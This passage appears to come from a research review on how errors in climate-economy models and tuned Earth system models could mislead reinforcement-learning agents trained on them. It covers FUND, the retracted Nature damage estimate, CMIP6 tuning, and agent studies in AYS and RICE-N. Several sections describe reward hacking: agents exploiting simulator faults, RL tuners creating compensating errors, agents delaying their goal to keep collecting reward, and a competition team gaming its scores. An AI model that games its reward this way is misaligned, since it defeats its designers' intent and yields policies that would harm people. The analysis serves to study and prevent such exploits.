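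Both sides agree that the model needed changes, but they disagree on how much the fault mattered. David Anthoff and Richard Tol, who develop FUND, published a response. According to Ackerman's *The Tol controversy*, one party's account of a bitter dispute, Tol also asked the journal to retract or correct the article, and it declined. *The Kzinti Lesson* (Rabett, 2014), a blog post hostile to Tol, quotes a later statement by Ackerman that the flaw was specific to FUND 3.5 and that later versions had fixed it. Tol's *Debating climate economics* (2016) replied to a second critique that Ackerman and Munitz published the same year. He wrote that their concerns were not new, that they had highlighted strengths of FUND and that they were repeating old mistakes, but he also listed a few improvements to FUND that their criticism had prompted.

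FUND's treatment of agriculture had other problems besides the division. Its crop estimates came from studies published between 1992 and 1996. Later research found that many crops suffer most on days above about 32 °C, which an average temperature does not capture. Ackerman reported that quick fixes to some of the agricultural problems would add $10 to $16 to the social cost of carbon, roughly tripling it.

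An agent could not cause the near-division by zero, because the divisor contains T*, which is drawn before the agent acts, and not the actual temperature. The fault could still ruin the agent's training. Averages of numbers that have been divided by something close to zero don't converge as the sample grows, because a single new draw can outweigh all the earlier ones. An agent might therefore learn from one set of training runs that mild warming is very good for farms, and from another that it is ruinous. The risk is greater if the designers let the agent observe T*, because it could then learn to warm the planet to exactly 1.59 °C in the runs where doing so raises its reward.

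Designers could find this fault before training by plotting the formula for many draws or looking for absurd harvests. They would also notice two agents with opposite policies. When an agent exploits a fault through its own actions, designers get no such warning, because every training run rewards the same behaviour.

FUND also has formulas whose weak spots depend on the agent's actions. It limits the damage to water supplies to 10% of a region's income, so once damage reaches the limit, further warming costs nothing more in that category. Its value for lost ecosystems depends on the speed of warming, ΔT per year, through the factor

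(ΔT/0.025) / (1 + ΔT/0.025)

This factor rises more and more slowly as warming speeds up. Warming by 1 °C over 40 years gives a factor of 0.5 each year, or 20 in total. The same warming over ten years gives 0.8 each year, or 8 in total. An agent could therefore cut this damage by 60% by warming the planet four times as fast, leaving aside growth in population and income and the small effect of species loss on the value.

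It probably wouldn't gain overall, because another FUND formula makes farm losses rise with the square of the speed of warming. That protection depends on both modules staying in the simulator. A designer who removed the agriculture module after reading the audit would also remove the main penalty for rapid warming.

The same ecosystem formula divides by the number of surviving species. An agent could drive that number towards zero with very fast warming, but the modellers added a safeguard that stops it from falling below 1% of its original value.

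### One country's data and a retracted estimate

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They estimated how changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth in regions within countries. They projected that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049 and 62% of world output in 2100.

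In a critique published in August 2025, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang noted that the projected loss for 2100 was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, and traced the difference to Uzbekistan. Removing that country cut the projected loss from 62% to 23%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) states that the economic data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 contained errors that disproportionately influenced the results.

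A small country can have this much influence because economists usually fit such models by minimising the sum of squared errors. A growth figure ten times further from the fitted line than another adds a hundred times as much to that sum. The calculation may not weight countries by the size of their economies.

Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and PIK, published a second critique a week later. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so data from ten of them contain less information than ten independent observations. Schötz argued that the study had therefore understated its uncertainty, and that its results were not statistically significant after correcting for this correlation.

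Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data, added controls for anomalies and allowed for correlations between regions. Their estimates for the middle of the century changed only a little:

| Estimate for mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of world output | 19% | 17% |
| Annual damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | 6 times | 5 times |

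These figures don't contradict the fall from 62% to 23%, because Bearpark and colleagues kept the original method, removed Uzbekistan from the data and looked at 2100, whereas the original authors also changed the method and reported results for mid-century. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision did not resolve his objection. He said it accounted for correlations between nearby regions but ignored strong ones between distant regions in the same economic zone. The original authors replied that the correlations weakened with distance.

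*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK took responsibility for the oversight and announced that the authors would submit a new version for peer review (*Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025).

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, had just used the estimates to update its scenarios of economic losses from climate change. Critics used the retraction to attack climate economics in general, according to *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a defence of the field by the EDHEC Climate Institute.

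In a 2026 critique for the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, Hopper argued that Kotz and colleagues had added up the effects of a temperature change over too many years and should have let those effects fade with time. For example, an effect of 1% a year adds up to 10% over ten years if it stays constant, but to only about 2% if it halves every year.

EDHEC replied to the critics with its own projections, which use different data, without the faulty figures for Uzbekistan. They agree with the retracted estimates in sign and order of magnitude, which supports the view that the damage is substantial. This agreement doesn't show whether the loss by 2100 is nearer 23% or 62%, since both figures have the same order of magnitude.

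An agent can't change Uzbekistan's growth figures from the 1990s, but it can change the temperature that goes into the fitted curve. The data error made every extra degree look more harmful, so an agent trained on the original curve would cut emissions too fast. Suppose that avoiding the whole loss in 2100 would cost 30% of output. That would be worth paying under the original curve but not under the curve without Uzbekistan. The error would probably not matter for the choice between limiting warming to 2 °C and doing nothing, because the authors' estimates of damage are five or six times the cost with either curve.

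Peer reviewers missed the fault, and *Nature* published the critiques almost 16 months after the paper. Refitting the damage function without each country in turn, to see whether the result jumps, is a simple check that could have found the fault sooner. Designers should run it before training, because retracting a paper doesn't change the policy an agent has already learned, so the agent would have to be retrained.

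### Damage to output or damage to growth

Hopper's objection is part of a longer dispute about how long the harm from a hot year lasts. In DICE, warming reduces the level of output, which recovers as soon as the temperature falls, apart from a small lasting effect through lost investment. If warming reduces growth instead, each year starts from a lower base and the losses accumulate.

Suppose that a certain amount of warming lowers output by 1% in its first year and then persists for 80 years. The first-year loss would be the same whether the warming affects only the level of output or slows growth by one percentage point every year. By the end, output would still be 1% lower in the first case but about 55% lower in the second.

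Economists try to distinguish level effects from growth effects by looking at what happens after a hot year. If heat affects only the level of output, growth falls by a point in the hot year and is a point higher the next, as output recovers. If heat permanently changes the economy's path, growth does not rebound. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) devoted part of their supplement to this question, and Kotz and colleagues tried to measure how long the effects last.

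The estimate gets less certain as researchers include more years, because they have to add up one coefficient for each year and each has its own error. If ten coefficients have independent errors of equal size, the error in their sum is about three times the error in any one of them. Leaving out later years, as Hopper recommends, reduces the noise but may also remove a real effect. The data may therefore not settle the question for a long time, although the answer can matter more than the choice between a square and a fourth power.

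Modellers often include growth damage in a small IAM by converting it into a function of temperature. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* takes its lowest damage function from DICE-2016. Its highest comes from Burke and colleagues and has growth losses that depend on temperature over the previous five years. The paper converts these growth losses by adjusting an ordinary damage function step by step until it reproduces the same loss of output.

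The converted function can give the right loss along the paths used to fit it, but it no longer depends on past temperatures. An agent could exploit this by letting the planet overheat and cooling it later with carbon removal or reflective aerosols. If warming cuts annual growth by one percentage point for 20 years, output ends up about 18% below its old path and stays there. In a simulator whose damage depends only on the current temperature, the loss disappears once the planet cools. The agent would receive full credit for a recovery that would not occur in reality, and would learn to postpone emission cuts.

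Growth damage can mislead an agent in the other direction too. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* reports that even the sign of warming's effect is uncertain in the growth data. If an error in a curve turned a loss into a gain of one percentage point a year, output after 80 years would be 2.2 times what it would be without that gain. An agent trained on such a curve would warm the planet on purpose, because the reward would exceed any saving from cheaper emission cuts.

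## What tuning hides in coupled Earth system models

Much of a damage function is guesswork, whereas an Earth system model (ESM) rests on well-tested physics, and anyone can compare its climate with measurements. But that comparison is not fully independent, because modellers tune the model by adjusting uncertain parameters until its output matches some of those measurements. Two errors can cancel in a tuned model, and a policy that changes only one of them will then get the wrong score.

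An emulator fitted to a tuned ESM inherits its errors, so the problem also reaches the faster simulators that agents would use.

### Which numbers modellers adjust

An ESM divides the atmosphere into grid cells, typically 25 to 300 km wide. Most clouds and showers are smaller than that, so modellers represent their average effect with approximate formulas called parameterisations. These formulas contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as how fast a rising cloud mixes with the air around it.

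Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, describe the usual order of tuning. Modellers first tune individual formulas, often in a model of a single column of air. They then tune the atmosphere, ocean and land separately, using observed conditions in place of the missing parts. Finally, they couple the parts and adjust the whole system.

Modellers mainly tune the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. The planet receives about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²) from the sun and should send nearly all of it back to space. An error of 1 W/m² typically shifts the global temperature of a coupled model by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m² on balance, so changing their effect by 5% can correct an error of that size. Modellers often do this by adjusting the fall speed of ice crystals. If the crystals fall faster, the model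 has fewer ice clouds, so more sunlight gets in and more heat escapes.

Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters. The energy balance was a decisive target for 70% of the centres, and the global mean temperature for 26%. Centres most commonly adjusted the parameters for cloud droplets and ice crystals, which 65% changed frequently.

For a long time, modellers published little about tuning. The international model comparison that preceded the IPCC's 2013 report did not require groups to describe how they tuned their models. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that some modellers saw tuning as tinkering that didn't belong in a scientific paper, and that others may have worried about giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg,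 may have been the first article devoted to the subject, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. The Hamburg group called its procedure "artisanal in character", in a passage quoted by *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization*.

Some groups now automate part of the tuning. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) first rules out parameter values that give unacceptable results, a step called history matching, and then runs an automated search. It also states that any change to a model's physics requires retuning. Replacing one module of an ESM is therefore a less clean experiment than replacing the climate module of DICE. A better module can make the simulated climate worse if the old module's error was cancelling an error elsewhere.

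*Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* documents errors that offset each other in ICON, a German climate model. In the default set-up, ICON could reach a reasonable energy balance only by absorbing too much sunlight and losing too much heat. Its cloud cover, at 59.3% of the globe, was too low.

An agent that controlled reflective aerosols would probably gain if the model had too little cloud. These particles cool the planet more above dark ocean than above bright cloud, so such a model is likely to exaggerate their effect. Designers could find the fault before training, because satellites measure sunlight and heat separately, but they would miss it if they checked only the balance between the two.

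### Two models with the same past

Burning coal and oil releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur, which forms aerosols that cool it. Scientists know the strength of the first effect fairly well and that of the second poorly. Suppose that greenhouse gases add 3.0 W/m² of forcing, and that the temperature rises by a fixed response R for each unit of total forcing:

ΔT = R · (3.0 + A)

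Here A is the aerosol forcing, a negative number. Two models with different values of R and A can produce the same warming so far:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response R, in °C per W/m² | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Aerosol forcing A, in W/m² | −0.8 | −1.625 |
| Warming so far | 1.1 °C | 1.1 °C |
| Warming if both forcings double | 2.2 °C | 2.2 °C |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing rises to 5.0 and aerosols stay the same | 2.1 °C | 2.7 °C |
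| Warming if the aerosols disappear | 1.5 °C | 2.4 °C |

These invented figures leave out the time the ocean takes to warm. The total warming so far gives one equation with two unknowns, R and A, so any response R fits if A = 1.1/R − 3.0.

The two models agree as long as both forcings grow in proportion, so an agent that kept burning the same mix of fuels in the same way would never encounter the error. It encounters the error when it closes coal plants, filters their smoke or lets carbon dioxide grow faster than the aerosols. Today's aerosols cause 0.4 °C of cooling in model 1 and 1.3 °C in model 2.

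Suppose an agent can remove all the aerosols, and the health benefits of cleaner air are worth 1% of output. With the damage function of DICE-2023, the extra warming costs 0.36% of output in model 1 and 1.58% in model 2, so the agent cleans the air in model 1 but not in model 2. If it trained on the wrong model, the world loses about 0.6% of output in either case, which is large compared with the gain of at most 0.64% from training on the right model. Both models would have passed a check against total past warming.

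### Signs of compensation in real models

In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found this pattern in a group of real models. Their total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of about two, largely because their aerosol forcing differed threefold. The models that responded most strongly to forcing had the smallest total forcing, so simulated past warming varied less across the group than one would otherwise expect.

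Hourdin and colleagues write that this pattern could mean some groups had tuned their models to twentieth-century warming, deliberately or not. They add that there are other explanations and that the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models. In their survey, 35% of centres rated past warming as a very important or decisive target, and 30% would not consider it at all.

A group can also tune to past warming unintentionally, for example by leaving a sensitive parameter alone once the match is good. A model that failed to match past warming would probably never be published. The 2012 Hamburg paper, as quoted in *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny* (2016), concluded that matching past warming "has effectively lost its purpose as a model quality measure".

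Tuning a climate model to match past warming can make its physics less realistic. The US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory's CM3 model warmed too little over the twentieth century because aerosols affected its clouds too strongly. After the developers had finalized the model, tests showed that they could have obtained more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size. But the size they needed was smaller than satellite measurements of droplets support. An automatic tuner rewarded only for matching past warming would have chosen this unrealistic value.

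### A sensitivity chosen to fit the record

Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, give an unusually open account of tuning to past warming. In 2013 their group corrected several programming errors in how the Hamburg model treated energy and clouds, and the model's climate sensitivity roughly doubled to about 7 °C. Low clouds over the tropics, which reflect sunlight, now disappeared quickly as the model warmed.

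The group didn't want to undo the corrections, and the model had no aerosol effect to strengthen at the time, so they decided to reduce its sensitivity to about 3 °C by changing the clouds.

Measuring sensitivity in the full model takes weeks or months. The group used a shortcut, running the atmosphere alone for ten years with the observed sea surface and again with a sea surface 4 °C warmer. The difference shows how much more heat the planet loses for each degree of warming, λ. The new sensitivity S is then approximately

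S_new = S_old · λ_old / λ_new

The old model had a climate sensitivity of 3.5 °C. The corrected model lost only about half as much extra heat per degree of warming, which raised its sensitivity to 7 °C. Both runs finished overnight, so the group could track the sensitivity from version to version.

The most effective control was the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. Raising it removed most of the increase in sensitivity. Later changes pushed the sensitivity back up to 4.8 °C, and the group then had to trade it off against Arctic sea ice that was too thin and tropical land that was too dry. The final model has a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C, and the average of 100 runs follows observed warming closely.

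Mauritsen and Roeckner set no limits on the individual cloud effects that make up this total, and they note that these effects may differ from independent estimates. An agent that changed only greenhouse gases would depend mostly on the total, but one that brightened clouds over one part of the ocean would depend on the individual effects, and the temperature record wouldn't show if those were wrong.

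They also checked whether stronger aerosol cooling could have hidden the 7 °C sensitivity. In a two-layer climate model, the high sensitivity alone produced about 0.5 °C too much warming. Raising the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to around 1.5 W/m² restored the overall match but made the simulated temperature too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising.

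The shape of the warming curve can therefore distinguish models whose end points are too similar to tell apart. The planet's energy imbalance, another common check, would not have distinguished the two versions. In 2011 it was 0.76 W/m² in the standard version and 0.80 in the compensated one, both within the observed range of 0.71 ± 0.10.

A further adjustment could hide high sensitivity without spoiling the curve. Mauritsen and Roeckner approximate the warming over a century as

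T = F / (λ + ε · γ)

where F is the forcing, γ measures how readily the deep ocean takes up heat, and ε measures how strongly that uptake slows surface warming. Their standard values are λ = 1.65, ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.8. In the 7 °C version λ is 0.85, which raises the warming over a century by only 44%, although the eventual warming is about two and a half times as large. Raising ε to 2.2 would cancel the 44%.

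If the real planet combined a high sensitivity with such a slow response, an agent trained on the standard model would see nearly correct warming at first and far too little later. Discounting would reduce the weight of the later error in the agent's score. A strict comparison with the temperature curve therefore limits compensation by aerosols but still allows a slow response to offset high sensitivity.

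### A ceiling on ice crystals

Many clouds over the Southern Ocean and the far north contain both ice crystals and liquid droplets. Liquid reflects more sunlight than ice, so as the climate warms and liquid replaces ice, these clouds become brighter and slow the warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner explain that this effect is stronger in a model that starts with more ice.

CESM2, a newer version of CESM, limited the number of ice crystals in a cloud. This left too little ice and weakened the brake on warming. The model's climate sensitivity was above 5 °C, yet its simulation of the twentieth century still looked reasonable. Jiang Zhu and colleagues discovered that something was wrong when they simulated the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The model cooled by more than 11 °C, nearly twice the roughly 6 °C that geological evidence indicates.

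In a 2022 paper, Zhu and colleagues removed the limit and shortened the time step of the cloud calculations. These changes largely eliminated the excess cooling, lowered the sensitivity to about 4 °C, and weakened the effect of aerosols on clouds by 20%. The repaired model matched twentieth-century warming well. One would expect sensitivity and aerosol cooling to fall together like this if they had partly offset each other before the repair.

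This error affects an agent whenever it changes emissions. On the DICE-2023 damage curve, doubling carbon dioxide would eventually reduce output by 8.7% if climate sensitivity is 5 °C and by 5.5% if it is 4 °C. An agent trained on the original CESM2 would therefore cut emissions too fast and overvalue anything that cools the planet. Validation against the ice age revealed the fault, which validation against modern records had missed. But if modellers start tuning to the ice age, it will no longer be an independent test.

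### Hot models

CESM2 was one of several "hot models" in CMIP6, the international comparison that supplied simulations for the IPCC's 2021 report. Climate sensitivities in CMIP6 ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, but the IPCC used several kinds of evidence to judge that the true value was likely between 2.5 and 4 °C. It therefore constrained its main temperature projections with observed warming and its own sensitivity estimate instead of simply averaging the models. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues advised other researchers not to weight all models equally either.

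An agent trained on a plain average of CMIP6 models would be biased by the hot models and cut emissions too fast. Weighting models by how well they reproduce past warming helps only if they match it for the right reasons, because compensating errors can also produce a good match. Warming since the 1970s is a better guide than total past warming, since global aerosol cooling changed little in that period. Several of the hot models show the same cold decades as Mauritsen and Roeckner's two-layer experiment.

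Agreement between models can also mislead. Mauritsen and Roeckner calculated the range of sensitivities expected if modelling choices varied at random, and found that the two generations before CMIP6 had fewer very sensitive models than this predicts. One possible reason is that groups discarded such models before publication, as the Hamburg group did with its 7 °C version. An agent's designers might then take the narrow spread as independent confirmation when it partly reflects what modellers considered acceptable.

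### How far modellers can compensate

Modellers reply that nobody can build a climate model without tuning and that physics limits what tuning can do. *Are general circulation models obsolete?* calls tuning an intrinsic and universal part of model development. Each formula first has to work on its own, within a set tolerance, and the coupled model has to conserve energy, mass and water. Tuning then looks for parameter values that satisfy all these constraints together. RealClimate distinguishes between choosing the best value of an uncertain parameter, within reasonable bounds, and adding artificial flows of heat to correct the climate. Modellers have done both, but adding artificial flows is now much rarer.

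Hourdin and colleagues go further and describe some compensation as "probably unavoidable and desirable". A realistic climate requires an energy balance accurate to a few tenths of a watt per square metre. Many models save computing time by not recalculating radiation at every step, which alone can cause an error of several watts per square metre. The same argument for compensation applies to models used to train agents. A model with an untuned error of 1 W/m² could be a degree too warm or too cold, and even a constant temperature error makes a damage function misestimate damages on hot paths.

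Evidence is mixed on how much room the constraints leave. The Hamburg group's 2012 paper compared three differently tuned but plausible versions of one model and found that tuning affected sensitivity less than expected. In a later version of the same model, changing one mixing rate changed sensitivity by roughly a factor of two. Designers therefore can't assume that a result about one version holds for the next. Hourdin and colleagues recommend that groups release two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning, which would show designers which rewards depend on the tuning.

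### An agent that does the tuning

Researchers have begun to use learning agents to adjust parameters. Nath, Schemm and colleagues (2026), in *Making Tunable Parameters State-Dependent in Weather and Climate Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reset parameters at every step based on the state of the simulated climate. The agent's actions set the parameters, and its reward rises as simulated temperatures get closer to observed ones. Such an agent can create compensating errors directly, and doing so can raise its reward.

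In the first of three simple test models, an agent adds or removes heat to hold a single temperature at its target. The successful agents learned to apply steady cooling, which resembles the artificial heat flows that modellers have mostly abandoned.

The second model is a column of air with 17 levels. With conventional fixed parameters, it had errors of 5 °C or more high in the atmosphere, but in one version it was almost exactly right near the ground. The agents reduced the errors higher up and introduced new ones near the ground. Their reward is based on the average squared error, so removing a 10 °C error at one level lowers the sum of squared errors by 100, while adding a 3 °C error at another raises it by only 9. The result is worse for anyone who later connects the model to a damage function, which depends on surface temperature.

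The third model divides the Earth into 96 bands of latitude. Each band absorbs sunlight, exchanges heat with its neighbours and loses heat to space at the rate A + B · T, where T is its temperature. The model treats the whole planet as ocean, so it has no Antarctic continent and is far too warm near the South Pole. The standard value of A is 210 W/m². Agents trained with the most reliable algorithm raised it there to between about 250 and 310, so that the surface lost more heat at any given temperature. This reduced the error without adding the missing land, for which Nath and colleagues write that the agents "partially compensate".

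They noticed this because they checked errors by latitude and inspected the parameters the agents had chosen. But the evaluations in their main text all use the present climate, so they don't test how the adjusted model responds to more greenhouse gas. With fixed parameters, an extra forcing F warms this model by F/B, whatever the value of A. The researchers allowed B to vary only between 1.95 and 2.05, so a constant change in A would have little effect on the model's response.

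However, their agents can change A whenever the temperature changes. If an agent raised A by 1 W/m² for each degree of warming, the planet would lose heat as if B were 3 instead of 2, and doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by 1.3 °C instead of 2.0 °C. The reward encourages this because it penalises any departure from today's temperatures, including real warming. The study doesn't show that agents do this. If they did, a second agent that learned climate policy in the adjusted model would greatly underestimate the harm from emissions.

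In the tropics and middle latitudes, agents that each controlled one region and regularly shared what they had learned generally did better than a single agent. *FedRAIN-Lite* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, reported a similar advantage. When Nath and colleagues merged the regional agents into one policy for the whole planet, the errors grew. Hourdin and colleagues think that if a parameter needs different values in different regions, the formula may be wrong. An agent that supplies those values improves the fit, which may give modellers less reason to repair the formula.

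If researchers know the true parameter values in advance, they can test whether a tuning method finds them or merely compensates for errors. *Climate Model Tuning with Online Synchronization-Based Parameter Estimation* (2025) uses a simple atmosphere model with known parameters in place of the real world. The researchers gave a copy of this model wrong values for six parameters and let their method adjust them. The parameters converged to the true values, and the copy's error fell from 3.12 to 0.52, about the same as the 0.53 of a model that had the true values from the start.

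The copy had the right equations, so there was no structural error for tuning to hide. A better, harder test of Nath and colleagues' agents would be to generate the observations with a model that includes Antarctica, train the agents in the model without it, and then add the same greenhouse forcing to both. If the two models warmed by different amounts, the adjusted model's good fit to the present climate would be no evidence that it could score a climate policy.

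## Agents trained in climate-economy simulators

Nath and colleagues' agents adjusted the parameters of a climate model. Other researchers have trained agents to choose climate policy, and their work directly tests whether agents find the faults that economists and climate scientists have documented. The first such study appeared in 2019. Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) could still cite only a handful of others in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations*.

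### A world with three variables

Several of these studies use AYS, a tiny climate-economy model that Kittel and colleagues created. Its variables are the excess carbon in the air (A, in billions of tonnes), yearly economic output (Y, in dollars) and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy (S, which the model measures in units of energy):

dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = 0.03 · Y − θ · A · Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

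Emissions E come from fossil energy, and R is the renewable energy produced. Total energy demand is proportional to output. The share that fossil fuels supply is

Γ = 1 / [1 + (S/σ)²]

where σ is the level of knowledge at which renewable and fossil energy cost the same. Using renewables adds to S, which lowers the fossil share in later years.

The simulation starts with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon, output of $70 trillion and a fossil share of 98%. Output grows by 0.9% a year at first and stops growing when excess carbon reaches 350 billion tonnes. If nobody acts, the world moves towards that level of carbon, with output staying at about $48 trillion and no renewable energy. Researchers call this state the black fixed point. At the green fixed point, there is no excess carbon, and output and knowledge grow forever.

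Each year the agent can do nothing, halve the economy's underlying growth rate, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or do both. The run ends early if output falls below $40 trillion or carbon passes a limit, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues set at 345 billion tonnes. According to the equations, an inactive agent would reach that limit in about 22 years.

Strnad and colleagues trained the first agent in AYS in 2019. Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, then compared four learning algorithms under three rewards:

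| Reward | What the agent receives each year |
|---|---|
| Distance | The squared distance from the limits on carbon, output and knowledge |
| Policy cost | The same, but halved if the agent takes one action and quartered if it takes both |
| Sparse | 1 for reaching the green point, −1 for crossing the carbon or output limit, otherwise 0 |

The distance reward led agents to the green point most consistently. With the policy-cost reward, agents did nothing as often as they could, but only after an expensive start. Under all three rewards, agents began with the same mix of actions, using both measures together in 75% of the first 50 years and cheaper renewables alone in the other 25%, but their later actions differed widely.

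Wolf and colleagues connect this pattern to the argument that early climate action has cumulative benefits. Agents in AYS favour early action because the carbon limit is close and renewables become cheaper with use. DICE leaves out this fall in costs, and its optimiser starts slowly. An agent's advice on timing therefore depends heavily on how the modellers represented innovation.

The policy-cost reward also encourages early action, because its penalty for acting grows as the agent nears the goal. Wolf and colleagues rescale each variable so that it starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as it grows without limit. With the limits they list, the distance reward is about 0.31 at the start and 1.9 at the green point. Taking both actions reduces the reward by three-quarters, a loss of 0.24 in the first year but 1.4 near the goal. Real climate measures don't become six times as expensive as the state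 of the world improves. The growing penalty probably didn't decide the result, since agents also acted early under the two rewards without it.

### Agents as a way to debug models

Wolf and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning as a general tool for debugging and analysing IAMs. Their main example is a set of starting points from which their agents always failed. They traced the failures to exponential growth in output, which needs ever more energy. If the world starts with too little renewable knowledge, fossil fuels meet that demand and carbon soon crosses its limit. They note that this isn't obvious from the equations.

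An agent's failure to reach the goal doesn't prove that the goal is unreachable. One of the four algorithms, A2C, struggled under every reward even after extensive tuning, and Wolf and colleagues say the exact failure conditions need more work. Because the model has only three variables, dynamic programming on a fine grid could determine whether the goal can be reached.

Agents also can't reveal an error built into every run of the simulator, however long they train. In AYS, all excess carbon decays at 2% a year, so only 14% of a tonne remains after a century and eventually none does. The green point, which has no excess carbon, exists only because of this simplification, so a successful agent is rewarded for reaching a state that the real carbon cycle would not allow without carbon removal. People can find the error by comparing the equation with carbon-cycle research. Mattauch and colleagues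 criticised the same simplification in Lemoine and Rudik's model.

### What happened when agents had different interests

Rudd-Jones and colleagues placed up to eight agents in AYS. Each had its own output and knowledge, but all shared one atmosphere. When every agent had the distance reward, groups of six and eight reached the green point in about 90% of runs. In a pair where one agent had the distance reward and the other was rewarded only for output, the success rate fell to 7%.

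Another of their experiments comes closest in this literature to showing how an error in a damage module affects learning. Two agents had the distance reward, but the researchers reduced the climate damage to one agent's economy, in some runs to zero, to represent a region that suffers less from climate change. A modeller who underestimated damage would make the same change by mistake.

The less affected agent earned more reward, while the pair reached the green point less often. With damage at a quarter of its normal level, that agent's path closely resembled the path of an agent rewarded only for output, although its own reward formula had not changed. Ordinary training with lower simulated damage had thus produced a worse climate policy. The researchers did not calculate how much the agent would lose if damage were in fact normal, so the size of the harm is unknown.

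Training also exposed a flaw in the reward. In some runs with a partner rewarded for raising carbon, agents with the distance reward could earn more by only slowing their partner down and never reaching the green point, because reaching it ends the run and stops the yearly reward.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1.2 a year just short of the goal and 1.75 at the goal. If the run ends on arrival, an agent that arrives a century early gives up 120 for a single reward of 1.75. If it instead receives credit for all the years it would have spent at the goal, discounted at 1% a year, arriving is worth about 175. Rudd-Jones and colleagues dealt with this incentive to delay by using discounted future rewards.

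This exploit came from the rule for ending a run, not from the climate science. Someone has to add such a rule when turning a model into a training environment, so an audit of the original AYS equations would not have found the exploit.

### The audit of RICE-N

In 2022, the Quebec AI institute Mila and Salesforce Research held a competition using RICE-N, a simulator that combines DICE's model of the economy and climate with trade and negotiation among 27 fictional regions. Entrants designed negotiation rules, and agents trained under those rules acted as the regions. The organisers measured the results with a climate index and an economic index.

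The agents themselves had a different reward, which Zhang, Pang and Qin (2023), in *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation*, give as

r = L · [(C/L)^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)

Here L is the region's population, C is its consumption of domestic and imported goods, and α determines how quickly extra consumption loses value.

One team of entrants, Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), also examined the simulator in *AI4GCC*. They first held all five types of action constant throughout each run: mitigation (cutting emissions), saving, tariffs, desired imports and maximum exports. Each had ten levels, and the team ran all 100,000 combinations. The results fell on exactly 100 points when plotted by climate and economic index, because only mitigation and saving affected the indices, and ten levels of each give 100 outcomes.

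Every region took the same actions in these runs, so the runs couldn't show what happens when one region punishes another. The team tested that separately, using agents that had trained for 100,000 episodes without negotiation. They picked one region at random and made all the others impose a fixed tariff on it. They then compared its reward with that of a region facing no tariffs and one facing whatever tariffs the agents chose, running each condition 1,000 times. Even the highest tariff made no significant difference to the region's reward.

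In a second test, with fixed actions and heavy trade, a tariff left the target's reward unchanged and lowered the reward of the region that imposed it by 0.02% to 6.5%.

The cause was an accounting error between two parts of the trade module. If region B exported goods worth 10 to region A, and A imposed a 50% tariff, the simulator counted only 5 as consumption in A but subtracted the full 10 from B's consumption, just as it would without a tariff. RICE-N calculated the missing 5 as tariff revenue but never used it, so no region benefited from it.

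Trade itself lowered reward. With mitigation at 90% and no tariffs, ending all trade raised the regions' rewards by between 1% and 2,322%. Exports reduced a region's domestic consumption, and its imports didn't make up for the loss. Refusing a region's goods as punishment would therefore have raised that region's reward.

The 2,322% figure is the increase in reward, which can be far larger than the increase in consumption. The reward formula gives zero when consumption per head equals 1, so percentage changes in reward become huge near that point. If α were 0.5, for example, raising consumption per head from 1.01 to 1.26 would increase the reward by about 2,300%. The sign of the effect is therefore more informative than its size.

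Renting and colleagues also criticised how the simulator enforced agreements. RICE-N used action masking, which removes some of the actions an agent can choose, to stop regions from breaking their commitments. Under the bilateral rules supplied with the competition, each region had to follow the most ambitious proposal it had accepted. Each region sent and received about 54 proposals in total, so even random choices produced strict commitments. If a region accepts 27 random proposals with ten possible levels, the chance that at least one is at the highest level is 94%.

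The bilateral rules therefore scored better after one episode of training than after extensive training. Renting and colleagues openly used this in their own entry, submitting three versions of the rules, covering saving, mitigation or both, each trained for a single episode. They acknowledged this was against the spirit of the competition, but the organisers had said this track was purely about optimising the scores.

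Zhang, Pang and Qin noticed that in the standard version of RICE-N, all 27 regions ended up with the same minimum mitigation rate of 90%, and they objected that this ignored regional differences. Masking may also explain this uniformity, because a rule that enforces the highest of many proposals would produce it even if the agents had learned nothing about climate change.

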